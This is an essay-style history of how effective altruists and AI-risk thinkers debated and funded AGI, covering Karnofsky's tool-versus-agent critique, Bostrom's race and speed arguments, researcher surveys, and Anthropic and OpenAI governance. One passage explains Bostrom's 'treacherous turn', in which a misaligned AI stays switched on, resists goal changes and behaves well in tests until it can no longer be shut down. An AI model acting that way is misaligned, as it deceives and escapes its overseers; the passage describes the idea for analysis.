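Yudkowsky answered the argument about tools by saying that an AI able to find better plans than people can would need a model of the world, an understanding of what its user wants and a way to search an enormous number of possible actions. Getting those parts right takes much the same expertise whether the machine acts or only advises. Advice can also do harm. If an AI recommends a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, its users may have to take the claim on trust. An AI rewarded for accurate predictions could tell a patient that death is certain, and the patient's despair could make the prediction come true.

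He also disputed that software usually works as a tool. Factory robots move without a person approving each movement, and trading programs buy and sell shares faster than anyone could approve the orders. Muehlhauser added that agents would be more useful and more profitable than tools, so even if the first six teams built only tools, the seventh might build an agent.

Yudkowsky questioned the 90% chance of disaster, asking how Karnofsky could know that 100 experts would miss something. He argued that human values are complicated, but not infinitely so. Both men replied that the Institute's purpose was broader than Karnofsky supposed, since it wanted specialists who could judge any approach to safe AI, including tools. Karnofsky answered that a broad mission made the staff's ability matter more, because donors would have fewer specific results to judge them by.

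### How the objections have aged

For some years, the prediction that AI would be a tool rather than an agent looked accurate. The first widely used language models mostly answered questions and left people to act on the answers. They were far more general than Karnofsky had expected and much less like agents than Yudkowsky had expected. Developers have since let such models run programs, use websites and carry out long tasks by themselves.

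Karnofsky was right that choosing an action and carrying it out are separate steps. But this makes a tool easy to turn into an agent, because a developer only has to run the commands that a model writes instead of displaying them. Muehlhauser's point about incentives explains why companies did so. Karnofsky had also expected a tool to show its reasoning, but engineers still can't read most of what happens inside a large neural network.

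His doubts about a safety proof that nobody can test have lasted better. AI companies train a model, test it, release it and correct what goes wrong, rather than writing down a goal and proving it safe. This gives them some of the feedback Karnofsky wanted. But the method works only when people survive the failure, so his objection still applies to any system powerful enough to kill everyone the first time it seriously fails. MIRI's current call for a halt rests on a similar judgement.

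He was also right that useful AI would transform the field well before superintelligence arrived, and researchers now do most alignment work on existing models. But he was wrong that the subject itself would probably become irrelevant, since the leading AI companies all employ people to work on it. The objection about tiny probabilities still applies to anyone who relies on them, but most people who now worry about AI think the chance of catastrophe is at least several per cent.

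### Beckstead and the Oxford connection

Nick Beckstead, a philosophy student who moved between the two communities, read a draft of Karnofsky's critique. According to *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (Muehlhauser 2013), Beckstead had been director of research at Giving What We Can and a summer analyst at GiveWell, sat on the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and had just joined Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. Ord was there too, so people who had started with global poverty were now colleagues of people who studied extinction.

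Beckstead's doctoral thesis at Rutgers University, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), gave effective altruists a philosophical case for changing their priorities. He argued that what matters most, in expectation, is the general path humanity's descendants take over millions of years or longer. One way to improve that path is to prevent extinction, and another is to make a lasting improvement to a civilisation that survives. He distinguished an action's immediate benefits from its "ripple effects". A bed net helps the child who sleeps under it, and it may also have small effects on later generations through the life that child goes on to lead. On his view, those later effects could matter more.

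The conclusion depends on some contestable assumptions. Beckstead wrote in *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, a plan for the dissertation, that reducing existential risk becomes the top global priority if one adds up benefits to everyone, present and future, and is neutral about risk. Relaxing these assumptions significantly makes the far future matter much less and health in poor countries more pressing.

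Beckstead also addressed the worry that his argument favours long shots over near-certain good. Long shots are hard to avoid altogether. Suppose someone can save 1,000 lives for certain, but may swap this for a 99.9% chance of saving a million. Each further swap multiplies the number of lives by 1,000 and lowers the probability by a thousandth of its current value. Every swap looks worth making, but after 10,000 of them the chance of saving anybody is about one in 22,000. Anyone who finds this final gamble absurd has to refuse one of the swaps along the way, or hold that beyond some point saving more lives adds almost no value. Karnofsky's method avoids the problem only where the probabilities are guesses, but in this example they are known.

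Beckstead's thesis influenced later work on longtermism. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) cites it and Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" as precedents, and notes that Beckstead relied on less restrictive assumptions than Bostrom's total utilitarianism.

### Karnofsky changes his mind

Karnofsky came to take AI risk more seriously for different reasons, which had more to do with experts than with the value of the far future. His opinion was already shifting when he said, in a conversation about existential risk with Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky (2014), that he was interested in global catastrophic risks and did not think a sharp line separated them from existential ones.

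Karnofsky explained his change of mind in full in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, and more briefly in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016). In 2012 he had assumed that any important subject has experts somewhere. He thought that if computer scientists were ignoring the Institute, they probably had a good counterargument that they hadn't bothered to publish, and he guessed that it was the distinction between tools and agents.

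Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and got to know people who worked on machine learning. Their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the Institute's concerns, or afraid of looking unserious, and didn't seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing the concerns. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and thought it a clearer version of what the Institute had been saying for years. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, but it attracted a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that there was a problem. None of the critics Karnofsky read used his argument about tools. Reports from a conference on AI safety in early 2015 convinced him that there were no hidden counterarguments. He concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought more about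 the subject than Bostrom and the Institute's staff.

He also had technical reasons. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, and Karnofsky now thought this method might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. Modern methods also made it very hard to see how a program reached its conclusions. He still thought tools might work, but was less confident that anyone could build them. MIRI had improved its management in the meantime.

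This was a good reason to stop treating the experts' silence as evidence against the risk, but it was weaker evidence that the risk was large, because experts who have never studied a question can't provide much support for either answer.

Karnofsky, who had seen AI as a strange preoccupation of some effective altruists, now also thought that they had noticed an important problem early. He still believed that effective altruists gave too little weight to feedback, but the history of philanthropy had persuaded him that people sometimes achieve a great deal by careful reasoning without it. He was not certain that he had been right to change his mind, and still sympathised with people who held his old views. By then he was helping to run Open Philanthropy, and his new views were a major reason it decided to fund work on AI risk, including a grant to OpenAI the following year.

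## 2013 to 2016: the shared argument that AGI built too quickly could be catastrophic

By the time Karnofsky changed his mind, people in both communities who worked on AI mostly accepted the same argument about speed. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is its fullest statement from those years. He spread the steps over several chapters, and later writers have added to some of them, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

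1. AI capabilities can grow faster than anyone's knowledge of how to align them.
2. Some failures leave nobody in a position to correct them.
3. Competition penalises developers who are cautious.
4. Laws and institutions adapt slowly.
5. Extra time therefore lowers the risk, if people use it well.

### The steps of the argument

Bostrom expected capabilities to outrun alignment because an AI might take over the work of improving AI. He wrote the speed of improvement as

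rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into making an AI system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply all the effort. Once the system supplies most of it, each improvement also adds to the effort available for the next one. If recalcitrance stays the same and effort grows in proportion to the system's intelligence, that intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom thought the step from human-level AI to superintelligence was unlikely to take decades and more likely to take months, or even days.

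Alignment doesn't automatically speed up at the same time, because a system can write better programs without showing its developers what it is trying to do. It might help them find out, though, so someone who expects AI to do most alignment research has less reason to accept this step of the argument. Many people in the industry do accept it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies warned in the statement *Pacing the Frontier* that development could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".

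Engineers usually make a technology safe by studying its accidents. Bostrom argued that this could fail with superintelligence, because an AI with almost any goal has reasons to stay switched on, gather resources and stop people from changing the goal. A misaligned AI that understood its position would cooperate while its developers could still shut it down, and turn against them once they couldn't. He called this a treacherous turn. If he is right, good behaviour in tests is poor evidence of how a system will behave later. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving still has a similar worry, and in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. The worry is smaller if progress is gradual, since weaker systems would then fail first, in ways people survive.

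Bostrom called the effect of competition a "race dynamic". *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group summary of his book, explains that it can arise when several projects are close to building AI and the first to finish will gain a great deal. Each may then give up some safety for a better chance of winning. Governments can reason the same way. The US Treasury objected to a pause on the grounds that China wouldn't join it, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

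Bostrom also thought that a slow transition would give politicians time to respond, whereas in a fast one people would have to rely on existing preparations. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) develop this point in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, arguing that AI could compress a century of technological change into a decade. At that rate, the three years from the start of the Manhattan Project to Hiroshima would shrink to less than four months, but parliaments would presumably still need the same time to pass a law. Some of the problems they list would remain even if alignment succeeded. For example, whoever controlled a superintelligence might seize power, and states would have to settle who owns newly valuable resources in space and what rights digital minds have.

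To explain why more time would help, Bostrom distinguished two kinds of danger. A state risk, such as the risk from asteroids, grows with the time spent exposed to it. A step risk comes from making a transition, and its size depends much less on how long the transition takes. For example, running through a minefield twice as fast doesn't halve the danger. Bostrom treated superintelligence mainly as a step risk and judged that the other dangers people faced in the meantime were small, so he concluded that it made sense to arrive later and better prepared.

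### How a race erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) put the claim that competition penalises caution into mathematical form, modelling a race between teams to build the first AI. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published the report, and Shulman worked on it as a research fellow at MIRI, according to MIRI's *New Paper*. Bostrom used the results in *Superintelligence* a year later.

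Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is

score = c − s

and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's level of safety. A team with capability 1.2 and safety 0.9 scores 0.3. It loses to a team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.4, which scores 0.4, and the world then faces a 60% chance of disaster.

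A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A second parameter, µ, measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is 2, the gap in skill between the best and worst possible teams is twice what a team can gain by dropping every precaution. When µ is close to 0, skill hardly matters and no team takes any precautions.

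The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. The easiest case is the one where nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing to a rival. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway:

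gain = ε × s × e / µ

loss = ε / n

The two are equal when s = µ / (e × n), capped at 1. With two bitter rivals (e = 1) and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half. With four, each chooses one quarter. Two rivals half as hostile (e = 0.5) would both choose complete safety.

Teams that know their own capability, but not anyone else's, choose according to how strong they are. A team with capability c takes

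s = c / (e × n − e + 1)

again with a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the biggest risks. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team looks at its margin over the runner-up and chooses s = margin / e. If it were any safer, the runner-up would do better by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. A leader who is 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival therefore takes a 70% risk of disaster.

With µ at 2, the formulas give the following chances of disaster:

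| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

With two bitter rivals, each team's safety is half its capability, and the stronger team always wins. The stronger of two random teams has an average capability of 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3, which gives the 33% risk of disaster.

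More teams and more hostility between them raise the danger, as one would expect. More surprisingly, knowledge can raise it too. Two teams that don't know either team's strength have no reason to take risks, because each is as likely as not to be ahead. If each knows only its own strength, a weak team takes risks, which does harm when both are weak. If they also know each other's strength, they take risks whenever they are closely matched, which happens more often than both being weak.

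There are exceptions. When capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, adding teams makes a weak winner less likely. At µ = 10 and enmity 1, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%. When µ and enmity are both low, teams that know every team's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

Armstrong and his co-authors therefore suggested that teams could merge, share discoveries or agree to take more precautions than they would choose alone, and that researchers could favour technical approaches in which cutting corners gains little. Secrecy about capabilities might also help, but it would make it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement.

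The model gives good support to the claim that competition penalises caution, but it doesn't include time, so it can't show that a later AI would be safer. It also assumes that every team knows exactly how much danger each precaution removes. In a real race, the teams that underestimate the danger would skip the most precautions, and the outcome could be worse than the table suggests. On the other hand, some precautions also make a product work better, and customers may avoid a company whose systems misbehave.

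*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) applies game theory to a newer version of the problem, in which two developers must each decide whether to let AI systems design their own successors. Conitzer argues that people don't yet have clear frameworks even for thinking about the likely outcomes. This makes any such analysis difficult, since the players need some idea of what they are choosing between.

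### How far the communities agree

Most people in both communities who have thought about AI accept that building it too fast would be dangerous. The claim is weak enough that someone who puts the risk at 1%, or who thinks the present pace is fine, can accept it.

People who think AGI built too quickly could be catastrophic disagree about how fast is too fast. MIRI holds that any pace is too fast until someone knows how to align a superintelligence. People who expect gradual progress, as Karnofsky did, can accept fairly fast development as long as developers have time to learn from one generation of systems before they build the next. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes surveying American and Chinese experts as a step towards agreement on when development could safely continue, but predicts that their answers would currently contradict each other.

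Estimates of p(doom) vary widely. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice*, put the risk from unaligned AI at one in ten over the next century. In an interview reported in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, the DeepMind researcher Neel Nanda gave extinction a probability of at least 10% and called that "ridiculously high". The blogger Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) cites estimates of 50% from Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI to start an alignment non-profit, and about 80% from Daniel Kokotajlo, who also left OpenAI. The estimates don't divide neatly between effective altruists and others, because several of these people have ties to both groups.

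Whether someone supports slowing AI development depends at least as much on what they think a delay would do as on their p(doom), the probability they assign to AI causing an existential catastrophe. Someone who puts it at 80% might oppose a pause because they expect the most reckless company to ignore it, while someone at 10% might support one because they consider a year's delay a small sacrifice.

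### Ways that slowing down could backfire

The best-known worry is hardware overhang, Bostrom's term for computing power that already exists when someone works out how to build a machine intelligence. The more of it there is, the more copies of the new system its owners can run, and the faster the system can improve. Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, summarised the consequences in *Superintelligence 27* for the same reading group in March 2015. People would have less opportunity to respond, and it would be harder to limit how much hardware an AI could reach. Small projects, which are less likely to be careful, would have a better chance of succeeding. Developers could rely more on brute force and would need less understanding of what they had built.

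Bostrom concluded that faster progress in hardware was probably bad. People who doubt the value of a pause use the same idea to argue that if developers stop training new models while chip makers carry on, they can resume later with far more computing power. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, the same budget buys four times as much after a four-year halt, and an increase that would have come gradually can come all at once.

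The argument was stronger in 2014 than it is now. At that time, demand from phones, games and ordinary computing drove most improvements in chips, so stopping AI research would hardly have slowed them. AI companies have since become some of the chip industry's biggest customers, so a long halt would reduce the money available for new chips. A pause that covered chips as well as training would leave less of an overhang but would be harder to negotiate.

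A second worry is that careful developers would stop and careless ones would take the lead, as Shane Legg had argued in 2008. In the race model, by contrast, everyone is usually safer when a team drops out, but that model assumes all teams are equally willing to take risks. If the most careful team drops out, the remaining teams are less careful on average, and this could outweigh the benefit of having fewer competitors. The result depends on how much the teams differ in how careful they are, and each company has an interest in thinking itself the careful one.

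If Bostrom's 2026 paper is right that safety research will speed up sharply once there is an AGI to study, an extra year close to the danger is worth far more than an extra year early on.

Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose the risk starts at 20%, an early year of research removes 2% of the remaining risk, and a late year removes 30%. One late year then reduces the risk as much as almost eighteen early ones. If developers spend a year studying a nearly dangerous system before they go further, the risk falls to 14%. Now suppose they also pause for two years early on, and the resulting overhang speeds up the later stages and cuts the year of study to six months. The risk then falls only to about 16%, so the pause has done harm. If the overhang cuts the study by only a month, the risk falls to slightly below 14%, so the pause has helped a little.

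A person can accept the whole argument about speed, give no weight to the person-affecting case for haste, and still want AI research to move quickly for now. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) describes the 2026 paper as a case for "cautious acceleration". But a developer who plans to pause late, when a pause is most valuable, may recognise that moment only after it has passed, or find that competitors won't stop.

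Grace's 2015 notes include a different sort of objection, from Kenzi Amodei, to Bostrom's judgement that the other dangers are small. There are at least 10²² visible stars, and none shows any sign of a civilisation that has spread through space. Something must make such civilisations very rare, and writers on the subject call it the Great Filter. It may be a hurdle that humanity has already passed, such as the origin of life. If it still lies ahead, it probably isn't a hostile superintelligence, because one that killed its makers and spread across the galaxy would be as visible as they would have been. The lack of visible civilisations would then be a reason to fear some other danger, perhaps one that comes before AI, and waiting would be riskier than Bostrom assumed.

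The argument is ingenious, but much of it is guesswork. Readers of Grace's post replied that an AI might destroy a civilisation and then not spread into space. They also thought the known dangers looked much too small to explain why we see no civilisations around 10²² stars, which suggests that the main obstacle is already behind us.

Even the effect of ordinary economic growth was in dispute. Yudkowsky argued that a richer world is more dangerous, because AI research in general benefits more from extra money and people than slow theoretical work on alignment does. Grace thought the opposite was true.

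### What AI researchers think

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. Most of them are neither effective altruists nor specialists in existential risk, so their answers give some indication of how far the worry has spread. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the 2024 round, whose results came out in 2026.

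In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked each respondent two of four differently worded questions about the chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports a median answer of 5% for three wordings and 10% for the fourth. Between a third and a half of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. In the 2024 round, according to Alexander, over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control, and 72% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority.

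Critics have questioned both the wording and the sample. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the objection that asking about the probability of extinction encourages people to see AI as an existential threat. Wording does affect some of the answers. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked one group in 2023 when machines would outperform people at every task, and another when machines could take over every occupation. The questions sound similar, but the dates for a 50% chance were 2047 and 2116. The answers about extinction varied less, at 5% or 10% for all four wordings.

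Only about 15% of the people invited in 2023 took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. Grace and colleagues found that most of the groups they compared responded at similar rates, which is somewhat reassuring, but the opinions of people who didn't reply are unknown. Even if all of them would have put the risk at zero, about 7% of everyone invited would still have given extinction a chance of 5% or more.

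British researchers got a very different impression by asking an open question. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that existential risk was not among the ten most common concerns and that only 3% of respondents worried about it most. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because a researcher can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about jobs or misinformation, which they may regard as nearly certain. But few respondents had made existential risk their main concern, as people in the existential-risk community have.

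The 2023 respondents also disagreed about whether AI should develop more slowly. Asked which pace would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35% chose slower progress, 38% faster progress and 27% the current speed. Opinion may have changed since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. The general public is at least as uneasy. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too quickly. Neither result can be compared directly with the 2023 figures, because the people and the questions were different.

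## 2015 onward: money and staff from both communities enter the AI companies

Some of the first people to take the danger of AGI seriously also helped fund the companies building it, beginning with DeepMind. Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis founded it in London in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman, when most investors thought AGI was science fiction. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and a major donor to the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), was an exception. Legg and Hassabis went to the Institute's annual conference that summer hoping to meet him, and Yudkowsky introduced them. Thiel's fund invested a reported £1.4 million. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who had debated tools and agents with Karnofsky, also invested. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for about £400 million.

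Elon Musk, another early investor in DeepMind, did not want Google to control AGI. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, and that somebody other than Google should do it first. They and several others launched OpenAI that December as a non-profit, with pledges of $1 billion.

Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years in March 2017, and Karnofsky joined its board. The grant was 3% of the sum pledged to OpenAI in 2015, but more than a fifth of the donations the non-profit actually received, which were about $135 million by OpenAI's later figures. Open Philanthropy said it expected more benefit from the partnership, which would give it some influence over how OpenAI handled safety, than from the money. It also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano,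 who both worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

### Anthropic and FTX

The Amodeis left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 with five colleagues. Former employees told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that the founders thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflict between Altman and Dario Amodei. Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community, and many were effective altruists.

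Several of Anthropic's first investors also came from these communities. Tallinn led its first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, took part. Tallinn was uneasy, and later said that it was good to have a company focused on safety, but that starting one was also "proliferation".

Anthropic raised $580 million in its next round, in April 2022. Of that, $500 million came from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, and its sister firm, Alameda Research, in return for non-voting shares. Bankman-Fried had gone into finance after MacAskill suggested that he could do more good by earning money and giving it away. He had also set up the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker that Nick Beckstead ran and MacAskill advised. It promised about $160 million to longtermist projects in its first seven months.

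In November 2022 FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money, and about $8 billion was missing because Bankman-Fried had let Alameda use their deposits. More than a million people lost access to their savings. The Future Fund's staff resigned, and dozens of projects never received grants they had counted on. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. EA had grown steadily until the scandal badly damaged it, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Anthropic suffered much less, since it kept the $500 million investment. FTX's administrators sold its Anthropic shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to repay creditors.

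### Why people who feared AGI helped to build it

Effective altruists went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind because they believed AI could do humanity enormous good as well as enormous harm, as Forlini (2026) explains in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. They also had a specific theory about how they could reduce the harm.

Universities can't afford to train the largest models, and some failures, such as a model deceiving the people who test it, may appear only in very capable ones. Researchers who want to study those failures before the public encounters them need to work at the companies that build these models. Staff and directors may also be able to influence a company's decisions, which is why Open Philanthropy wanted a seat on OpenAI's board.

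The most ambitious part of the theory was that a careful company could lead the field. It would then decide when to release the most dangerous systems, and its rivals might copy its precautions. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". Karnofsky, who now works there, has said that a leading company can develop safety measures cheap enough for others to adopt. He thinks the company wouldn't slow anyone down by leaving the race, because too many of its competitors don't believe in the risks and would welcome a better chance of winning and easier recruiting.

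There is some evidence that AI companies copy one another's safety policies, though a company can copy a policy without taking the same care. Anthropic published a policy in 2023 that tied further development to safety measures, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar ones within eight months.

People from these communities have continued to join AI companies. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes almost seven years of research at Open Philanthropy on four hypotheses: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". He then joined Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude. He thought this might be the most useful thing he could do, though he was unsure. He still considered the risk of catastrophe substantial and favoured restraint in building more capable systems.

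Some safety staff have moved to a competitor after losing faith in their employer. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, resigned in May 2024, complaining that the company had put products ahead of safety, and joined Anthropic. Fortune (2024) named Anthropic as the main beneficiary of such departures. Researchers have more leverage when they threaten to leave if a competitor is ready to hire them, so Anthropic may have strengthened the position of safety staff at other companies. It has also drawn safety staff away from OpenAI, where they might have had more to correct.

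### Did they speed up the race?

Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, has accused effective altruists of being a major early source of money and talent for two of the leading AI companies. The race model by Armstrong and his co-authors shows why this might matter. In the version where each team knows only its own strength, and capability is as important as in the table above, two bitter rivals run a 33% risk of disaster. Adding a third team like them raises the risk to 50%. If the third team's AI were perfectly safe whenever it won, which would be a third of the time, the risk would only fall back to 33%. When the rivals are half as hostile, a third team like them raises the risk from 19% to 25%, while a perfectly safe one lowers it to 17%. So in this model, a new company has to be far more careful than the others for its entry to reduce the risk.

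Safety researchers also made the technology more useful. At OpenAI, Dario Amodei led the research that produced the language model GPT-3. Jared Kaplan and other future founders of Anthropic showed in 2020 that language models improve predictably as they get bigger and are trained with more data and computing power, which gave investors a reason to pay for bigger ones. Christiano helped develop a way to train models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. He meant it as a step towards alignment, and OpenAI later used it to turn a language model into ChatGPT. Christiano has argued that the method was so simple that others would soon have found it anyway.

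The accusation of speeding up AGI also applies to the people making it. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more to speed up AGI than anyone else, because he had interested many people in it, helped DeepMind get funding and influenced the decision to start OpenAI. Altman had a motive to tease a critic, but Yudkowsky did introduce DeepMind's founders to Thiel.

Others would probably have built the same systems anyway, although perhaps not as soon. In 2012 a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and Google, Facebook and Baidu began hiring researchers in the field. In 2017 Google staff invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Neither of these developments required funding from effective altruists.

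The communities' money and staff probably mattered most where few others would have provided them. In 2010 hardly anyone would fund a company that said it was building AGI, so Thiel and Tallinn may have brought DeepMind forward by a year or more. By 2021 investors were looking for AI companies, and if Tallinn and Moskovitz had refused, someone else would probably have found $124 million for seven well-known researchers. The researchers were harder to replace than the money. Bensinger similarly says that "someone else would have done it" is a weaker excuse for effective altruists than for most people, because few others shared their combination of talents and beliefs.

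Scott Alexander has defended the people who took part. He argues that without them the race would now be between xAI, Meta and OpenAI, with no serious alignment research at any of them. He thinks the world would have gained perhaps two years, which would have been worth little because people start to worry about AI only when it becomes capable. His argument about timing is the stronger one, since time near the danger does seem to be worth more than time long before it. But Musk founded xAI after falling out with OpenAI, and fear of superintelligence was one of the reasons for founding OpenAI. If nobody in these circles had taken part, at least two of the three companies he names might not exist. That would have left Google and Meta, and possibly less of a race between them.

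The release of ChatGPT is evidence for both sides. Anthropic had a working chatbot by the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November anyway, so one company's restraint led to a delay of only a few months. But OpenAI's leaders reportedly wanted to be first after hearing that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. If so, Anthropic's work helped speed up OpenAI's release even though Anthropic was holding back its own.

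Another problem with the excuse that others will build AGI anyway is that everyone can use it. Altman and Musk started OpenAI because they expected Google to build AGI. The Amodeis started Anthropic because they distrusted OpenAI. Each group could truthfully give this excuse, and each gave the next group another competitor to point to.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI was the clearest test of the theory of influence from within. It had set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and taken $1 billion from Microsoft, but the non-profit's board still controlled the subsidiary. Karnofsky gave up his board seat in 2021, after his wife left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined the board later that year. Another member, Tasha McCauley, was a trustee of the British charity that then included the Centre for Effective Altruism.

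On 17 November 2023, Toner, McCauley, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the technology executive Adam D'Angelo dismissed Altman as chief executive. They said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats.

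The evidence only weakly supports many commentators' view that effective altruists dismissed Altman to stop a dangerous technology. Dismissing him took four of the board's six votes, and two of those four came from Sutskever and D'Angelo, who had no notable links with EA. Emmett Shear, who ran the company for a few days, said that the directors had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. In 2024 the law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust rather than worries about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

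Toner gave her own reasons in May 2024. She said that Altman had withheld information, sometimes lied, and given the board inaccurate accounts of the company's safety procedures, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also said that Altman had tried to get her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. Sutskever later testified that he had compiled a 52-page memo for the outside directors in which he accused Altman of a pattern of lying.

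Safety was therefore involved, at least for Toner, because a board can't oversee safety if the chief executive misleads it. That is different from wanting to halt a particular project. OpenAI published only a summary of WilmerHale's findings, so outsiders can't check how much weight each director gave to each complaint. Suspicion also persisted because the board approached Dario Amodei during the crisis about replacing Altman and merging OpenAI with Anthropic, which he declined to do. A director added to the suspicion by telling executives, who had warned that the company might collapse, that this could be consistent with OpenAI's mission.

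The episode suggests that a board seat doesn't give much control. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it, but they couldn't run the company without its staff or Microsoft's computers. Many employees also stood to lose money, since OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion.

Anthropic has a different safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to keep the company to its public mission. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, reports that the trust can still delay or stop a model's release. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, doubts that the trust will matter much now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, because the trustees have no authority over daily decisions. A former employee doubted that it had any meaningful power. The trust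 has never faced a public conflict like the one at OpenAI, so nobody knows whether the staff would obey it.

### Who gains when Anthropic's shares rise

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. The sale was the largest of its kind on record, raising $81.3 billion at $83 a share, and a private placement raised another $26 billion, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity*. Together, the two raised more than 800 times what Tallinn's group had invested five years earlier.

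"A.I. is moving too fast," Moskovitz told the New York Times in a statement quoted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). He said that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, had invested in Anthropic to promote safety, and that the company and its rivals should slow down. Moskovitz had once been a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board. Early in 2025 the couple moved their stake, now worth billions of dollars, into a non-profit so that they would not gain personally. Their spokesman declined to name the organization.

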